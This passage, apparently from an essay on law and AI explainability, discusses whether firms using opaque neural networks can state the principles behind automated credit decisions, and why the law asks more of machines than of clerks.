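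It is less clear how a firm that uses a large neural network would describe the "principles" it applied. If Duede is right, even the network's developers do not know what principles it follows. The firm could describe the data, the training and the effect of changing each input, but a court would have to decide whether that is enough. Firms that want to avoid the risk of an unfavourable ruling have a reason to use the readable scoring models that Rudin recommends.

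The provision CK relied on concerns automated decisions. If a clerk in the phone shop had turned her down on a hunch, she could not have used it to demand the principles behind the hunch. In this respect the law does require more explanation for machines' decisions than for people's. This stricter requirement is easier to defend for a credit agency than for a single clerk, because CK could have tried another shop if a clerk refused her, whereas an agency's mistake can affect her at every company that buys its scores.
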